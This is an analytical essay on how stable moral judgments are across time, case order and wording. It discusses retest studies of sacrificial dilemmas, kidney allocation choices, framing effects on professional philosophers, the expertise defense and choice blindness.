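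Indeterminacy also makes it harder to interpret how often first impressions agree with later verdicts. Suppose 60% of cases have a single considered verdict, which first impressions match 85% of the time. In the other 40%, half of the reasonable routes of reflection lead to one verdict and half to the opposite one. If an experimenter assigned each participant a route at random, impressions would match later verdicts in 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 71% of cases. She might conclude that first impressions are wrong 29% of the time, but only 9 of those 29 percentage points would be mistakes about a single considered verdict. In the other 20, an equally reasonable route would have produced a match. To distinguish the two kinds of mismatch, she would have to give different groups the same arguments in different orders and see whether the groups reached different verdicts.

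## Whether people give the same verdict a week later

Experimenters can more easily ask people the same moral question again a week later than have them reflect on it for a year. If someone reverses her verdict without having learned anything, at least one of her two answers differs from what she would judge after reflection, assuming she would reach a settled verdict.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people online, nearly all of them British, to judge six sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which an agent can cause one death to save five people. Participants rated whether the agent should act on a scale from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not), with "neither" at 4, and rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. After dropouts and failed attention checks, 288 people remained for the comparison between these two sessions, and 241 of them also completed a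 third session another six to eight days later.

| Dilemma | The act | Correlation, sessions 1 and 2 | Reversed | Correlation, sessions 2 and 3 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards one | 0.62 | 16% | 0.68 | 17% |
| Gas | Divert poisonous gas from five workers to one | 0.55 | 20% | 0.65 | 16% |
| Footbridge | Push a large man in front of a railroad car | 0.72 | 10% | 0.85 | 7% |
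| Transplant | Kill a patient for his organs | 0.61 | 8% | 0.69 | 6% |
| Expedition | Cut a fellow hostage's throat so that the others go free | 0.66 | 16% | 0.74 | 15% |
| Baby | Smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the group | 0.74 | 12% | 0.77 | 10% |
| Overall | | 0.66 | 14% | 0.74 | 12% |

Between the first two sessions, 49% of the ratings changed, by about two points on average. In 14% of ratings, the change crossed the midpoint, which counts as a reversal. Reversals averaged 3.6 points, so they were usually larger than a shift from 3 to 5. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint.

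The gas case, which has the same structure as the switch case, was the least stable of the six. A fifth of the participants reversed their verdict on it, twice as many as in the footbridge case. The transplant case had few reversals but also a fairly low correlation, probably because most people gave similar answers. When answers are that close together, small changes are enough to change their order and lower the correlation.

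The reversals were spread across many participants, not produced mostly by a few careless ones. Between the first two sessions, 46% of people reversed on no dilemma, 33% on one, 16% on two and 5% on three or more. If each verdict had an independent 14% chance of reversing, the figures would have been 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%.

Answers were somewhat steadier between the second and third sessions than between the first and second. Dropouts don't explain this, because Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a master's thesis on the same data, found that the correlation also rose, from 0.67 to 0.74, among the 241 people who completed all three sessions. They may have been settling on a view, or they may have begun to remember their answers. If they were settling, a person's first answer is a slightly worse guide to her view than her later ones.

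### Did they change their minds for a reason?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked in three ways for signs that participants had changed their answers because of better arguments.

The researchers first tested whether changed verdicts lasted, since a change made for a reason usually should. But people who had reversed their verdict between the first two sessions were more likely than others to reverse it again before the third, with odds 4.9 times as high in the published analysis and 7.6 times as high in the thesis.

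Random error would produce this pattern. Suppose each person has a fixed view of a case, and each answer has the same small, independent chance of misreporting it. Someone who has just reversed has given one right report and one wrong one, in either order with equal probability. She will almost certainly switch back if the wrong report came second and stay put if it came first. So half of the people who reversed should reverse again, compared with about 8% of those who did not, an odds ratio of about 11. If all changes lasted and new ones occurred at random across people, the ratio would be 1. The two estimates fall between these values, though the comparison is rough because the models behind them also adjust for differences between people and between dilemmas.

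Rehren related each participant's change between the first two sessions to their change between the last two and found a slope of −0.39. The slope would be 0 if every change lasted and −0.5 if the changes were all random error, because a rating that is too high by accident in the middle session produces a rise and then a fall. For a mixture of lasting and temporary changes, the slope is minus half the temporary share of the variance. About 78% of the variance in these changes was therefore temporary, and the rest could reflect real changes of mind. This estimate assumes that the errors were equally large in all three sessions, which the rising correlation makes doubtful.

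The second test used personality measures. If reasons caused most of the changes, reflective people should change their ratings more often. The researchers measured willingness to seek and accept contrary evidence, enjoyment of hard thinking, and performance on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. None of these predicted whether a rating would change. People who enjoyed thinking reversed their verdicts slightly more often, and people who solved the puzzles did so slightly less often. This is the weakest of the three tests, because a reflective person may think the case through the first time and have no reason to change a week later. The scale for enjoyment of thinking was also unreliable, because answers to its items were only weakly correlated.

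About 46% of participants said that they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study, and 16% said that they had changed their mind about at least one as a result. That 16% accounted for about 19% of the reversals, so they reversed only slightly more often than everyone else, and some of them had not changed any of their ratings.

Rehren concedes that results like these could have supported the view that people change their verdicts for good reasons, but cannot rule it out, since a person might change her mind for a good reason twice. It would be surprising if many people had done that within two weeks about a case involving a shark. A stronger test would give some participants arguments between the sessions.

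### How often a single answer misreports a view

If each person has a fixed view and each answer misreports it with probability *e*, two answers differ when exactly one of them is wrong:

$$2e(1-e)=0.14,\qquad e\approx 0.076$$

On this model, a single answer is wrong about 7.6% of the time. The model assumes that every verdict is a yes or no and that everyone is equally likely to err on every case.

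The estimated error rate depends on the second assumption. Suppose instead that 72% of verdicts never change, and that in the other 28% the person is so undecided that her answer is effectively a coin toss. Half of those answers would differ the second time, which again gives 14% reversals. This model also implies that half of the people who reverse will reverse again, so the persistence test can't distinguish it from the first model. But here the chance that a single answer misreports the person's view is 14%, assuming that undecided people have a view at all. As long as nobody is wrong more than half the time, the average error rate must lie between the two models' figures.

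The first answer from the woman with the switch case probably matches the view she would report most often over the next few weeks. Suppose that this view agrees with her considered verdict in 80% of cases. With an error rate of 7.6%, her first answer agrees with her considered verdict in 0.8 × 0.924 + 0.2 × 0.076 = 75% of cases. Noise therefore lowers the agreement by about five percentage points. The 80% is invented, and a retest cannot be used to estimate it.

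### Averages, questionnaires and longer gaps

In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), Helzer and colleagues questioned 122 adults in two sessions and concluded, more optimistically, that people's moral judgments are robustly consistent. Their test-retest correlation was also 0.66, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe their own result as a replication.

The two figures measure different things, though. Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas and correlated the averages, while the later figure is for single dilemmas. Averaging cancels some of the random error. If the five dilemmas all measured one underlying tendency equally well, a correlation of 0.66 between averages would imply a correlation of only 0.28 for a single answer. If the dilemmas had nothing in common, averaging would not help, and the single-answer correlation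 would also be 0.66. The true single-answer correlation is probably between these values, so single verdicts in the earlier study were probably less stable than the averages.

Helzer and colleagues were also mainly interested in whether people keep their relative standing, that is, whether those who are more in favor than others of sacrificing one person to save many remain so later. They found that people did, even across eight contexts known to affect such judgments. The verdicts themselves could still have changed a good deal. If everyone rated a dilemma between 1 and 5 on the seven-point scale and later rated it two points higher, the correlation between the two sets of ratings would be perfect, but everyone who had started at 3 would have reversed their verdict.

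Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong see no sign that answers to dilemmas are unusually unstable, even though dilemmas are designed to be hard. Their result falls in the middle of published figures for other instruments, which range from 0.44 for an interview about moral reasoning to 0.82 for one part of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. That questionnaire asks people how far they agree with statements such as that hurting a defenseless animal is one of the worst things a person can do. Another research group got between 0.46 and 0.75 from the same questionnaire. However, many of the other figures are for scores that combine several answers, so they have the same advantage as Helzer's averages.

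A fairer comparison comes from 127 people who completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire three times for Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith. Rehren reanalysed their answers statement by statement. Over two and a half years the correlations were between 0.68 and 0.73, and between 13% and 20% of answers reversed, depending on the topic. That is about the same share as reversed on the dilemmas after one week. Perhaps agreement with general statements is steadier than verdicts on dilemmas. Or perhaps most of the instability is present from the start and hardly grows with time, which would suggest random error rather than a slow change of opinion. A one-week retest of the same statements would help to decide between these explanations.

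### Easy cases and close calls

The averages so far don't show how widely cases differ. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Developers of AI tools often use such choices to teach a system people's moral preferences, and they usually ask each person only once. Boerstler and colleagues asked in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six pairs of patients among many others, reshuffling the patients' positions and the order of their features.

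In the larger of two experiments, with 52 people in the analysis, three of the repeated pairs were easy, and nearly everyone chose the same patient. People gave their own usual answer to these at least 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs they did so only 86% to 88% of the time, and individuals ranged from complete stability to an even split. Departing from one's usual answer 14% of the time indicates more instability than the 14% rate of reversals on the dilemmas. Given how much people varied, two randomly chosen answers by the same person to the same controversial pair would disagree in nearly one case in five.

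The unstable pairs were close calls by the participants' own standards. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to features such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list, then used those weights to calculate how far apart the two patients in each pair were. The wider the gap, the more stable the person's answer (a correlation of 0.43 on the controversial pairs). Participants also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair. Some of them may have been indifferent between the two patients, in which case choosing differently on different days was not a mistake.

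People looked less consistent when Boerstler and colleagues compared statistical models of their answers. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, only a little more than the 74% or so for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since even models of an imaginary person who applied one rule without exception agreed on only about 88% of pairs.

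Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and did so least often when seven features favored one patient and only one favored the other. Some participants used fewer features as the sessions went on, and others varied with no visible trend. Keswani and colleagues think a system that learns from people should follow a considered change of values and ignore fatigue, but they note that one cannot tell from choices alone which has occurred. The sample may make people look more consistent than they are, because 1,410 people took part and most did not complete three valid sessions.

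### Is the instability only in the survey?

One could object that all this is measurement error, since people may have stable moral views but answer carelessly when paid a dollar a session to read stories about sharks. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention the complaint of Bauman and colleagues that participants don't engage with such tasks as they would with real situations, and they recommend more research outside online surveys. Their main reply is that how much error matters depends on the purpose, just as an error of a centimeter is acceptable in building a garden shed but not a spaceship. Some researchers use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian or not, and about one participant in seven would be classified differently a week later. Nobody seems to know how stable the results are for another popular measure, which scores concern for consequences separately from adherence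 to moral rules. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of such instruments, found no longitudinal studies of it.

The kidney experiments are better evidence that the instability comes mostly from people's judgments rather than from careless clicking. Careless clicking should have made choices on the easy pairs unstable too, but the same people, using the same screens, were almost perfectly stable on those. Participants in the larger experiment also had to confirm each choice in a second window, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so slips of the finger were rare.

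Surdina and Sanborn (2017), in *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, reached a similar view using a different method. They gave students the Moral Foundations Questionnaire six times in under half an hour, with a slider so that nobody could reproduce an earlier answer exactly. If imprecise use of the slider caused all the variation, one source of random error should have been enough to explain it. Two sources fitted the data better, one for questions about harm and fairness and one for questions about loyalty, authority and purity. However, the changes were small, and all 66 students in the analysis studied psychology at one university. Answers in the first round also differed from those in the later five, which fits the hint in the dilemma study that first answers are a little unrepresentative.

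For someone trying to forecast her own considered verdict, it makes little difference where the error arises. If she consults her feelings about the switch case only once, a passing mood can affect her answer just as it would in a survey. But she can consult them more than once. If each answer has an independent 7.6% chance of misreporting her view, the majority of three is wrong only 1.6% of the time. If her answers are random, three are no better than one, but she will probably notice that they disagree.

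Demaree-Cotton and Rehren disagree about how much instability philosophers should tolerate. Demaree-Cotton writes that she might accept being wrong about 20% of her moral judgments. Rehren objects that moral mistakes can lead to bad laws and even to war, and that nobody would accept a science with that error rate. In the kidney experiments, the rate was close to zero for some questions and around one in seven for others, but both positions treat it as uniform. People who consult their intuitions about hard cases are asking the less stable kind of question.

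### An upper limit, and the errors it leaves out

Retest figures also limit how well a first answer could predict a considered verdict. Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, treats a rating as a true score plus a random error. If true scores stay the same between sessions and the errors are independent and equally large, the test-retest correlation is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from true scores. A rating *X* then cannot correlate with any other quantity *Y* more strongly than the square root of that share:

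$$|\mathrm{corr}(X,Y)|\le\sqrt{0.66}\approx 0.81$$

First ratings could predict at most 66% of the variance across people in the ratings they would give after ideal reflection, even if reflection only removed the noise. The limit would be about 0.74 for the gas case and 0.86 for the baby case.

The limit of 0.81 is too low if some participants changed their minds for good reasons, because 0.66 then understates the reliability of the ratings. It is too high if participants remembered their old answers and repeated them. The limit also assumes that the error in the first rating is unrelated to the considered verdict. Suppose a woman is irritable on the day she first hears about the footbridge, condemns the push more harshly than she otherwise would, and adopts a principle to justify her answer. If she still holds the principle a year later, her irritability that day has influenced her considered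 verdict, and her first answer could predict that verdict better than the limit allows.

These figures don't set a *lower* limit. In test theory, "true score" means only the part of an answer that would recur, including any recurring bias. In the dilemma study, for example, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong put the six stories in a random order for each participant but kept that order in every session. If reading about the surgeon just before the footbridge made a participant judge the push more harshly, it could do so all three times, and the effect would count towards her stability.

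## Whether order and wording change the verdict, even for experts

If the same bias affects people's answers every time they are tested, their judgments will look stable. Experimenters can expose such a bias by giving comparable groups the same cases in a different order or in different words. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman varied both order and wording with professional philosophers, who are more likely than most people to have already reached something like a considered verdict on the trolley cases. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they compare 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

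### One pair of cases, two orders

Each participant rated two trolley cases, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. One was the switch case. The other was either a push case, in which the agent shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into the trolley's path, or a drop case, in which the agent pulls a lever that opens a trapdoor under the victim.

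| Case | Average rating when it came first | Average rating when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

All three average ratings moved towards that of the case participants had just rated. The switch case moved most, from slightly good to slightly bad, and it is also the kind of case on which people most often reversed themselves after a week. Because the push case hardly moved, order changed how many people gave the switch and the push the same rating, from 24% when the switch came first to 45% when the push did. For the switch and the drop, 46% gave the same rating when the switch came first and 70% when the drop did.

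One could object that order is relevant here. A woman who has just condemned the push knows of an act much like throwing the switch that she thinks is wrong, and it may be reasonable for her to judge the switch more harshly because of it. This is a fair point about the ratings of the switch case alone, but a weaker defense of the change from 24% to 45%, because everyone had read both cases by the time they finished. Some of those who rated the switch first may have wanted to go back and change their answer, and a future experiment could let them.

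Schwitzgebel and Cushman told a random half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and how they might respond to variants of the case or other descriptions of it. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others over the first case (a median of 98 seconds against 49) and were less likely to rate the two cases alike (39% against 54%), so the instruction had some influence. But the researchers found no sign that it reduced the effect of order. A minute and a half is far less than a year of study, though it is more thought than most people give a trolley case.

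### "Saved" and "die"

The same participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will probably kill 800 people. Program A would save 200 of them, and Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die. On the first such problem they saw, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the wording mentioned deaths, compared with 32% when it mentioned people saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

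Participants then considered a second disaster scenario with the opposite wording, and their answers moved closer to an even split. Schwitzgebel and Cushman think the first wording acted as an anchor.

The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that it may be reasonable for people to respond differently to the two wordings. "200 people will be saved" could mean that *at least* 200 will be, and "600 people will die" could mean that at least 600 will. Program A would then be better than it looks in the first version and worse than it looks in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same influence on the second problem as on the first. They would also have expected a smaller effect among experts, who know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

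The effect is also less alarming because both programs save 200 people on average, so a person could reasonably be indifferent between them. If the wording merely sways her one way, she hasn't made a moral mistake. But her choice is weak evidence of what she would conclude after reflection, since she would have chosen differently if the options had been worded differently.

### Opinions that felt stable

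Near the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers who knew the trolley problem whether they had held a stable opinion about it before the experiment. Of all the philosophers, 40% said yes, and 20% considered themselves experts on the issue. The order of the cases seemed to influence these people slightly more than other philosophers, even though they should have been the hardest to sway. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two cases alike when the switch came first and 56% did when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. Chance could explain these differences between groups of philosophers. Still, a philosopher's report of a stable opinion was no sign that the order of the cases wouldn't affect her answer.

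However, someone with a stable opinion about a case may have no fixed view of which number on the scale matches it. Someone who has long thought that the switch is permissible and the push is not could rate the switch 3 on one day and 4 on another without changing her mind. This explains small shifts better than it explains why someone would rate the push and the switch the same when they are presented in one order but not the other.

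The study could also have missed a moderate advantage for experts. Showing the push first raised the share who rated push and switch alike from 24% to 45%, which multiplied the odds by about 2.6 (from 0.32 to 0.82). The researchers had a 95% chance of detecting a difference between philosophers and other academics only if this multiplier was about 2.3 times as large in one group as in the other. (They report the threshold as 1.23, which must be raised to the fourth power because they coded each variable as 1 or −1.) If each group split evenly between the two orders, their subgroup figures imply that the share who rated the cases alike rose from about 39% to 53% among philosophers and from about 33% to 60% among other academics. The philosophers' shift was about half as large, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08). The ratings of each case on the seven-point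 scale were a better test, with a 95% chance of detecting even a conventionally small difference, and they showed no significant advantage for philosophers.

For comparisons among philosophers, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the multipliers only if it was at least threefold to fivefold. So even if those with stable opinions were completely immune, the difference might not have reached statistical significance. The best evidence against such immunity is that the observed differences were in the opposite direction from what it would produce.

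The result on wording is firmer. The confidence interval runs from an odds ratio about a quarter smaller for philosophers than for other academics to one about twice as large. Philosophers are therefore unlikely to be much less affected by wording, at least on the disaster problems.

### From cases to principles

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) had earlier found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups. Their study also included cases of moral luck, such as two drunk drivers, only one of whom kills somebody, and cases that contrast causing harm with failing to prevent it.

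Their most striking finding was that the order of the cases affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing one. The principle could explain why pushing the man is worse than throwing the switch. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) recounts that 62% of the philosophers who saw the switch first endorsed the doctrine at the end of the questionnaire, compared with 46% of those who saw the push first. When the researchers also varied the order of a pair of moral-luck cases, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. For people with a doctorate and a background in ethics, it was 62% against 29%.

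Schwitzgebel thinks that order changed whether philosophers rated the two cases alike, and that some of them then chose a principle to match their ratings. If so, a passing influence on a first impression can affect a more general belief, which may then affect later verdicts. This would be a small, real example of the path dependence in the story of the woman who considers two arguments over a year. One commenter on his post objected that fitting principles to verdicts on cases is a perfectly good way to do ethics. Schwitzgebel replied that a philosopher who rationalizes may still arrive at the truth, but that philosophers' principles are probably not guiding their verdicts if those principles vary so much with the order of the cases, which philosophers themselves would call irrelevant.

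The 2015 study did not reproduce the effect. 59% of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switch first and 62% after seeing it second, a small difference in the opposite direction. The confidence interval excludes a 16-point gap like the one in 2012. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the new questionnaire was different: the disaster problems came between the trolley cases and the question about principles, there were no moral-luck cases, and half of the participants received instructions to reflect. Only 66 philosophers saw the push rather than the drop, received no such instructions, and did not know of earlier research on philosophers' answers, which is too few to settle whether the original finding was a fluke.

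The cases the philosophers saw did influence one of their principles. After the drop case, 32% said that it is better to harm one person face to face, in the course of helping several, than to do so less personally, compared with 22% after the push case. Principles may follow recent verdicts to some extent, but the large effect found in 2012 is not reliable.

Michael Otsuka has suggested that order may have influenced the whole profession. Thomson introduced a "loop" case, in which the side track curves back towards the five, so that the trolley would still reach them if the one man's body did not stop it. Otsuka wondered whether many philosophers think the bystander may turn the trolley here too because they met this case just after the ordinary switch case. He showed a class of students a footbridge case and then a looping version of it, before they had heard of the switch, and most of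 those willing to answer judged it wrong to kill the one in both. Otsuka described this in the comments on a post by Schwitzgebel, who replied there that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem. They saw no strong relationship between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they defend. This is some reassurance about verdicts that philosophers have worked on for long enough to publish, although a paper doesn't show which case its author met first as a student.

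### Why a gap between groups is a minimum

As in Demaree-Cotton's hypothetical study, the gap between two groups does not settle how many people order or wording would sway, but it does set a minimum. Suppose a share *b* of people would say yes under the first wording only, and a share *c* would say yes under the second wording only. Everyone else gives the same answer either way. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the shares who say yes under each wording, then *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub> = *b* − *c*, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. The share whose answer depends on the wording is

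$$b+c=|p_1-p_2|+2\min(b,c)\;\ge\;|p_1-p_2|.$$

This share also cannot exceed *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> or 2 − *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>, whichever is smaller. Leaving sampling error aside, the results above allow the following ranges:

| Judgment | Shares under the two conditions | Share of people whose answer depends on the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Push and switch are alike (everyone, 2015) | 24% and 45% | 21% to 69% |
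| The gamble is better (philosophers, 2015) | 32% and 79% | 47% to 89% |
| Doctrine of double effect (philosophers, 2012, two pairs of cases) | 28% and 70% | 42% to 98% |

Even the lower figures limit how accurate first impressions can be. If at least 47% of philosophers would change their verdict on the disaster problem when its wording changed, their first verdicts would match their considered ones at most 76.5% of the time on average (1 − *d*/2, where *d* is the share who would switch). This assumes that each philosopher has only one considered verdict on the problem.

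Showing both versions to the same people narrows the range, but some people change their answers even when the wording stays the same. If a woman's answer is a coin toss under both wordings, she will give two different answers half the time, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the wording swayed her. Experimenters should compare how often people change their answers between wordings with how often they do so when nothing else changes, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong put at 14% after a week for their dilemmas. The minimum from a comparison between groups remains valid because this wavering affects both groups equally.

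Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of framing effect in a within-subjects experiment. They concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of *some* moral judgments, which is a narrower claim than Sinnott-Armstrong's earlier sceptical argument from framing effects.

### How large the effects usually are

Demaree-Cotton answered that argument by collecting published effects of order and wording on moral judgments. In one of her examples, Nick lies to Kathy to sell her a car with a likely defect. Among participants who first read a version in which the two are strangers, 88% rated the lie as worse between friends, compared with 66% of those who read the version with friends first. Because the gap is 22 points, she takes 78% of people to be unaffected by the order. Across the thirty statistically significant effects in her table, this figure ranges from 60%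 to 96% and averages about 80%. She thinks that is probably high enough to give moral judgments at least some initial justification. She also expects order and wording to affect ordinary moral judgments less, because experimenters mostly use strange dilemmas about which people have weak opinions.

Demaree-Cotton's 80% needs correction in both directions. A gap between groups gives only the minimum share of people who switch, so at most 80% don't. But if 20% do switch, that alone implies an error rate of 10%, not 20%. Her average also leaves out comparisons that showed no effect, which makes framing look more powerful than it typically is.

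She also acknowledges that outside the laboratory, several influences may act on a judgment at once. If each of three influences had an independent 20% chance of deciding it, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 49%. She knew of no experiments that tested how such influences combine.

In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), including Sinnott-Armstrong, reviewed 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same options in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. When different groups read the different wordings, their judgments differed by an average of half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.50). If opinion would otherwise split evenly, that means roughly 60% would favor an option under one wording and 40% under the other.

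Selective publication may explain much of this. Small studies with weak effects were rarer than expected, and many results barely reached statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues estimated what the missing studies would have shown, the average fell to 0.22, or roughly 54% against 46%. This correction assumes that missing studies explain the lopsided pattern, so neither figure is exact.

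Demaree-Cotton infers from a 20-point gap that the frame has a 20% chance of determining a random person's judgment. McDonald and colleagues reject this inference and conclude that moral intuitions are less reliable than she suggests. Yet the average gap they find is also about 20 points before correction, and about 9 after it. They disagree with her more sharply about how much unreliability is tolerable, citing, as Rehren does, the consequences of moral mistakes in real life.

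The two reviews also cover different material. Most of the effects in Demaree-Cotton's review are order effects. She excluded the disease problem because it asks which program people would choose, and she doubts that such choices show what they think is morally right. McDonald and colleagues count it as a moral judgment, and the problem and its close variants supply 207 of the 243 effects they compared by type of scenario. Their average therefore mainly reflects choices between a sure thing and a gamble. The philosophers' gap of 47 points on the disaster problems is far above that average, so it isn't a good guide to the typical effect either.

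Framing effects seem to be real. The Experimental Philosophy Blog contrasts them with priming, the supposed influence of cues that people barely notice. Many priming experiments failed when other researchers repeated them, while the research on framing still looks solid. McDonald and colleagues report a similar contrast within moral psychology. An earlier review by Landy and Goodwin found that influences such as bad smells affect moral judgments less than many psychologists claim. Someone wondering whether her first impression of the switch case will last therefore has more reason to worry about how the case was described to her than about the smell of the room.

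### The expertise defense

Most participants in the early experiments were students, and many philosophers replied that the results were not evidence about trained judgment. Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, describes how they often compare philosophers to physicists and mathematicians. Nobody doubts those experts' judgment because untrained people get the same questions wrong, they argue, so nobody should doubt philosophers' judgment for that reason either.

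Mathematicians and physicists can test their hunches, though, while a philosopher with a bad intuition about the footbridge case gets no such feedback. Philosophical training could still help by teaching people to notice when two descriptions fit the same facts.

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tested philosophers with a story by Bernard Williams in which a captain is about to execute twenty villagers but offers to free the rest if a visitor shoots one of them. When the visitor was named Jim, 53% of undergraduates said he was morally obligated to shoot, compared with 19% when the visitor was "you". Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 9% saying that Jim was obligated and 36% that they themselves would be. In a trolley problem, 64% of philosophers said that "John" may throw the switch and 89% said that "you" may, again the reverse of what other researchers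 had found among students.

Tobia and colleagues concluded that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's but are not obviously better, and that defenders of philosophers' expertise now need evidence of their own. They considered the reply that philosophers might think their own motives are better than Jim's, which is close to Demaree-Cotton's doubt about such cases. They answered that a defender would have to show both that philosophers think their motives are better and that they are usually right.

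However, the groups were small. One experiment had 62 philosophers and the other had 49, and each experiment split them between two versions. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a larger study from 2021 that tested ethicists and laypeople for the same bias and found no significant effect in either group. Horvath and Wiegmann, who wrote the paper, think there is probably no such effect.

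This was one of five biases in their study, and the results for the others were mixed. With all five combined, framing influenced both groups, and the effect was larger for laypeople, but not statistically significantly so. Ethicists were clearly vulnerable to a version of the disease problem. They did better on a version of the shark dilemma, in which Carl can save the five swimmers at the cost of a fisherman's life. Laypeople agreed more that Carl should do it when the sentence ended with the five being saved than when it ended with the fisherman being killed, while ethicists showed no significant difference. One of the researchers later conceded that this advantage would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they had made, though he would bet on finding it again.

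Horvath and Wiegmann call the result cold comfort for the expertise defense, since nobody could have predicted from an armchair which biases ethicists would resist. That seems right, though it would be too strong to say that training does nothing. Their results fit the view that training protects against some biases but not others. That view would also fit the 2015 finding that philosophers shifted less in how often they rated two trolley cases alike. But such uneven protection would not entitle a philosopher to assume that her own first impression is safe.

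A reader of their summary objected that intuitions are useful for revealing people's commitments but are not evidence of moral truth. One reply was that bias matters on this view too, because it can hide people's commitments from them. Someone might agree that Carl should save the five, but have disagreed if the same sentence had ended with the fisherman's death. She couldn't learn from her answer alone which of the two judgments she would stand by.

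## Whether people know their own moral views and future choices

People who use their first impression to predict what they would judge after reflection need to know what that impression is. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick clipboard to test whether people know their own moral views. They asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent. The others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to use large-scale e-mail monitoring to fight crime and terrorism.

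The participants then turned back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explained them. Two of the three statements had been reversed. As the participants turned the pages, a slip of paper with some of the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, uncovering reversed versions printed underneath. Their marks on the scale had not moved, so someone who had strongly agreed that the surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter also repeated each position to the participant, so that nobody would misunderstand what the rating implied.

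Participants noticed 41% of the reversals at once, usually saying that they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. A few more said in the debriefing that something had felt wrong. Participants accepted slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% of them missed at least one. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged which side each recorded explanation supported. Counting only unanimous judgments, 53% of the participants had argued at least once for the opposite of what they had marked.

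Psychologists use the term choice blindness for people's failure to notice that they have been given something other than what they chose. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment, in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. On some trials the experimenter secretly handed them the other face, and they failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time.

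In the study of moral statements, the missed reversals seem to have been spread across participants rather than concentrated in a careless minority. About 70% of participants missed at least one reversal, which is almost exactly the share expected if everyone had the same independent chance of missing each one, allowing for the trials that Hall and colleagues had to discard. The share would have been lower if a few inattentive people had accounted for most of the misses. Participants were also not indifferent to the statements, since the reversals they missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points. Even when they had given an extreme answer of 1 or 9, they missed 31% of the reversals. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing the reversals. Similarly, philosophers who reported stable opinions on the trolley problem were no less susceptible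 to order effects.

Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that these people had no real opinions, because that would mean half of the Swedish population had no opinion on some of the most prominent moral issues of the day. Another explanation is that participants trusted what they saw on the survey form. A woman who sees her own mark next to a statement has good evidence that she agreed with it, and she may reasonably trust that evidence more than a faint sense that she didn't. If so, the trick measures how easily false evidence about her opinion can override her own sense of it. She might still have given her original answer if asked again, just as most people gave the same answers when they judged the sacrificial dilemmas again a week later.

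Hall and colleagues argue against theories on which feelings produce moral judgments, since arguing for the wrong side should then have felt wrong. This argument has less force against first impressions of the footbridge case, because a statement about whether society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity may never have aroused much feeling.

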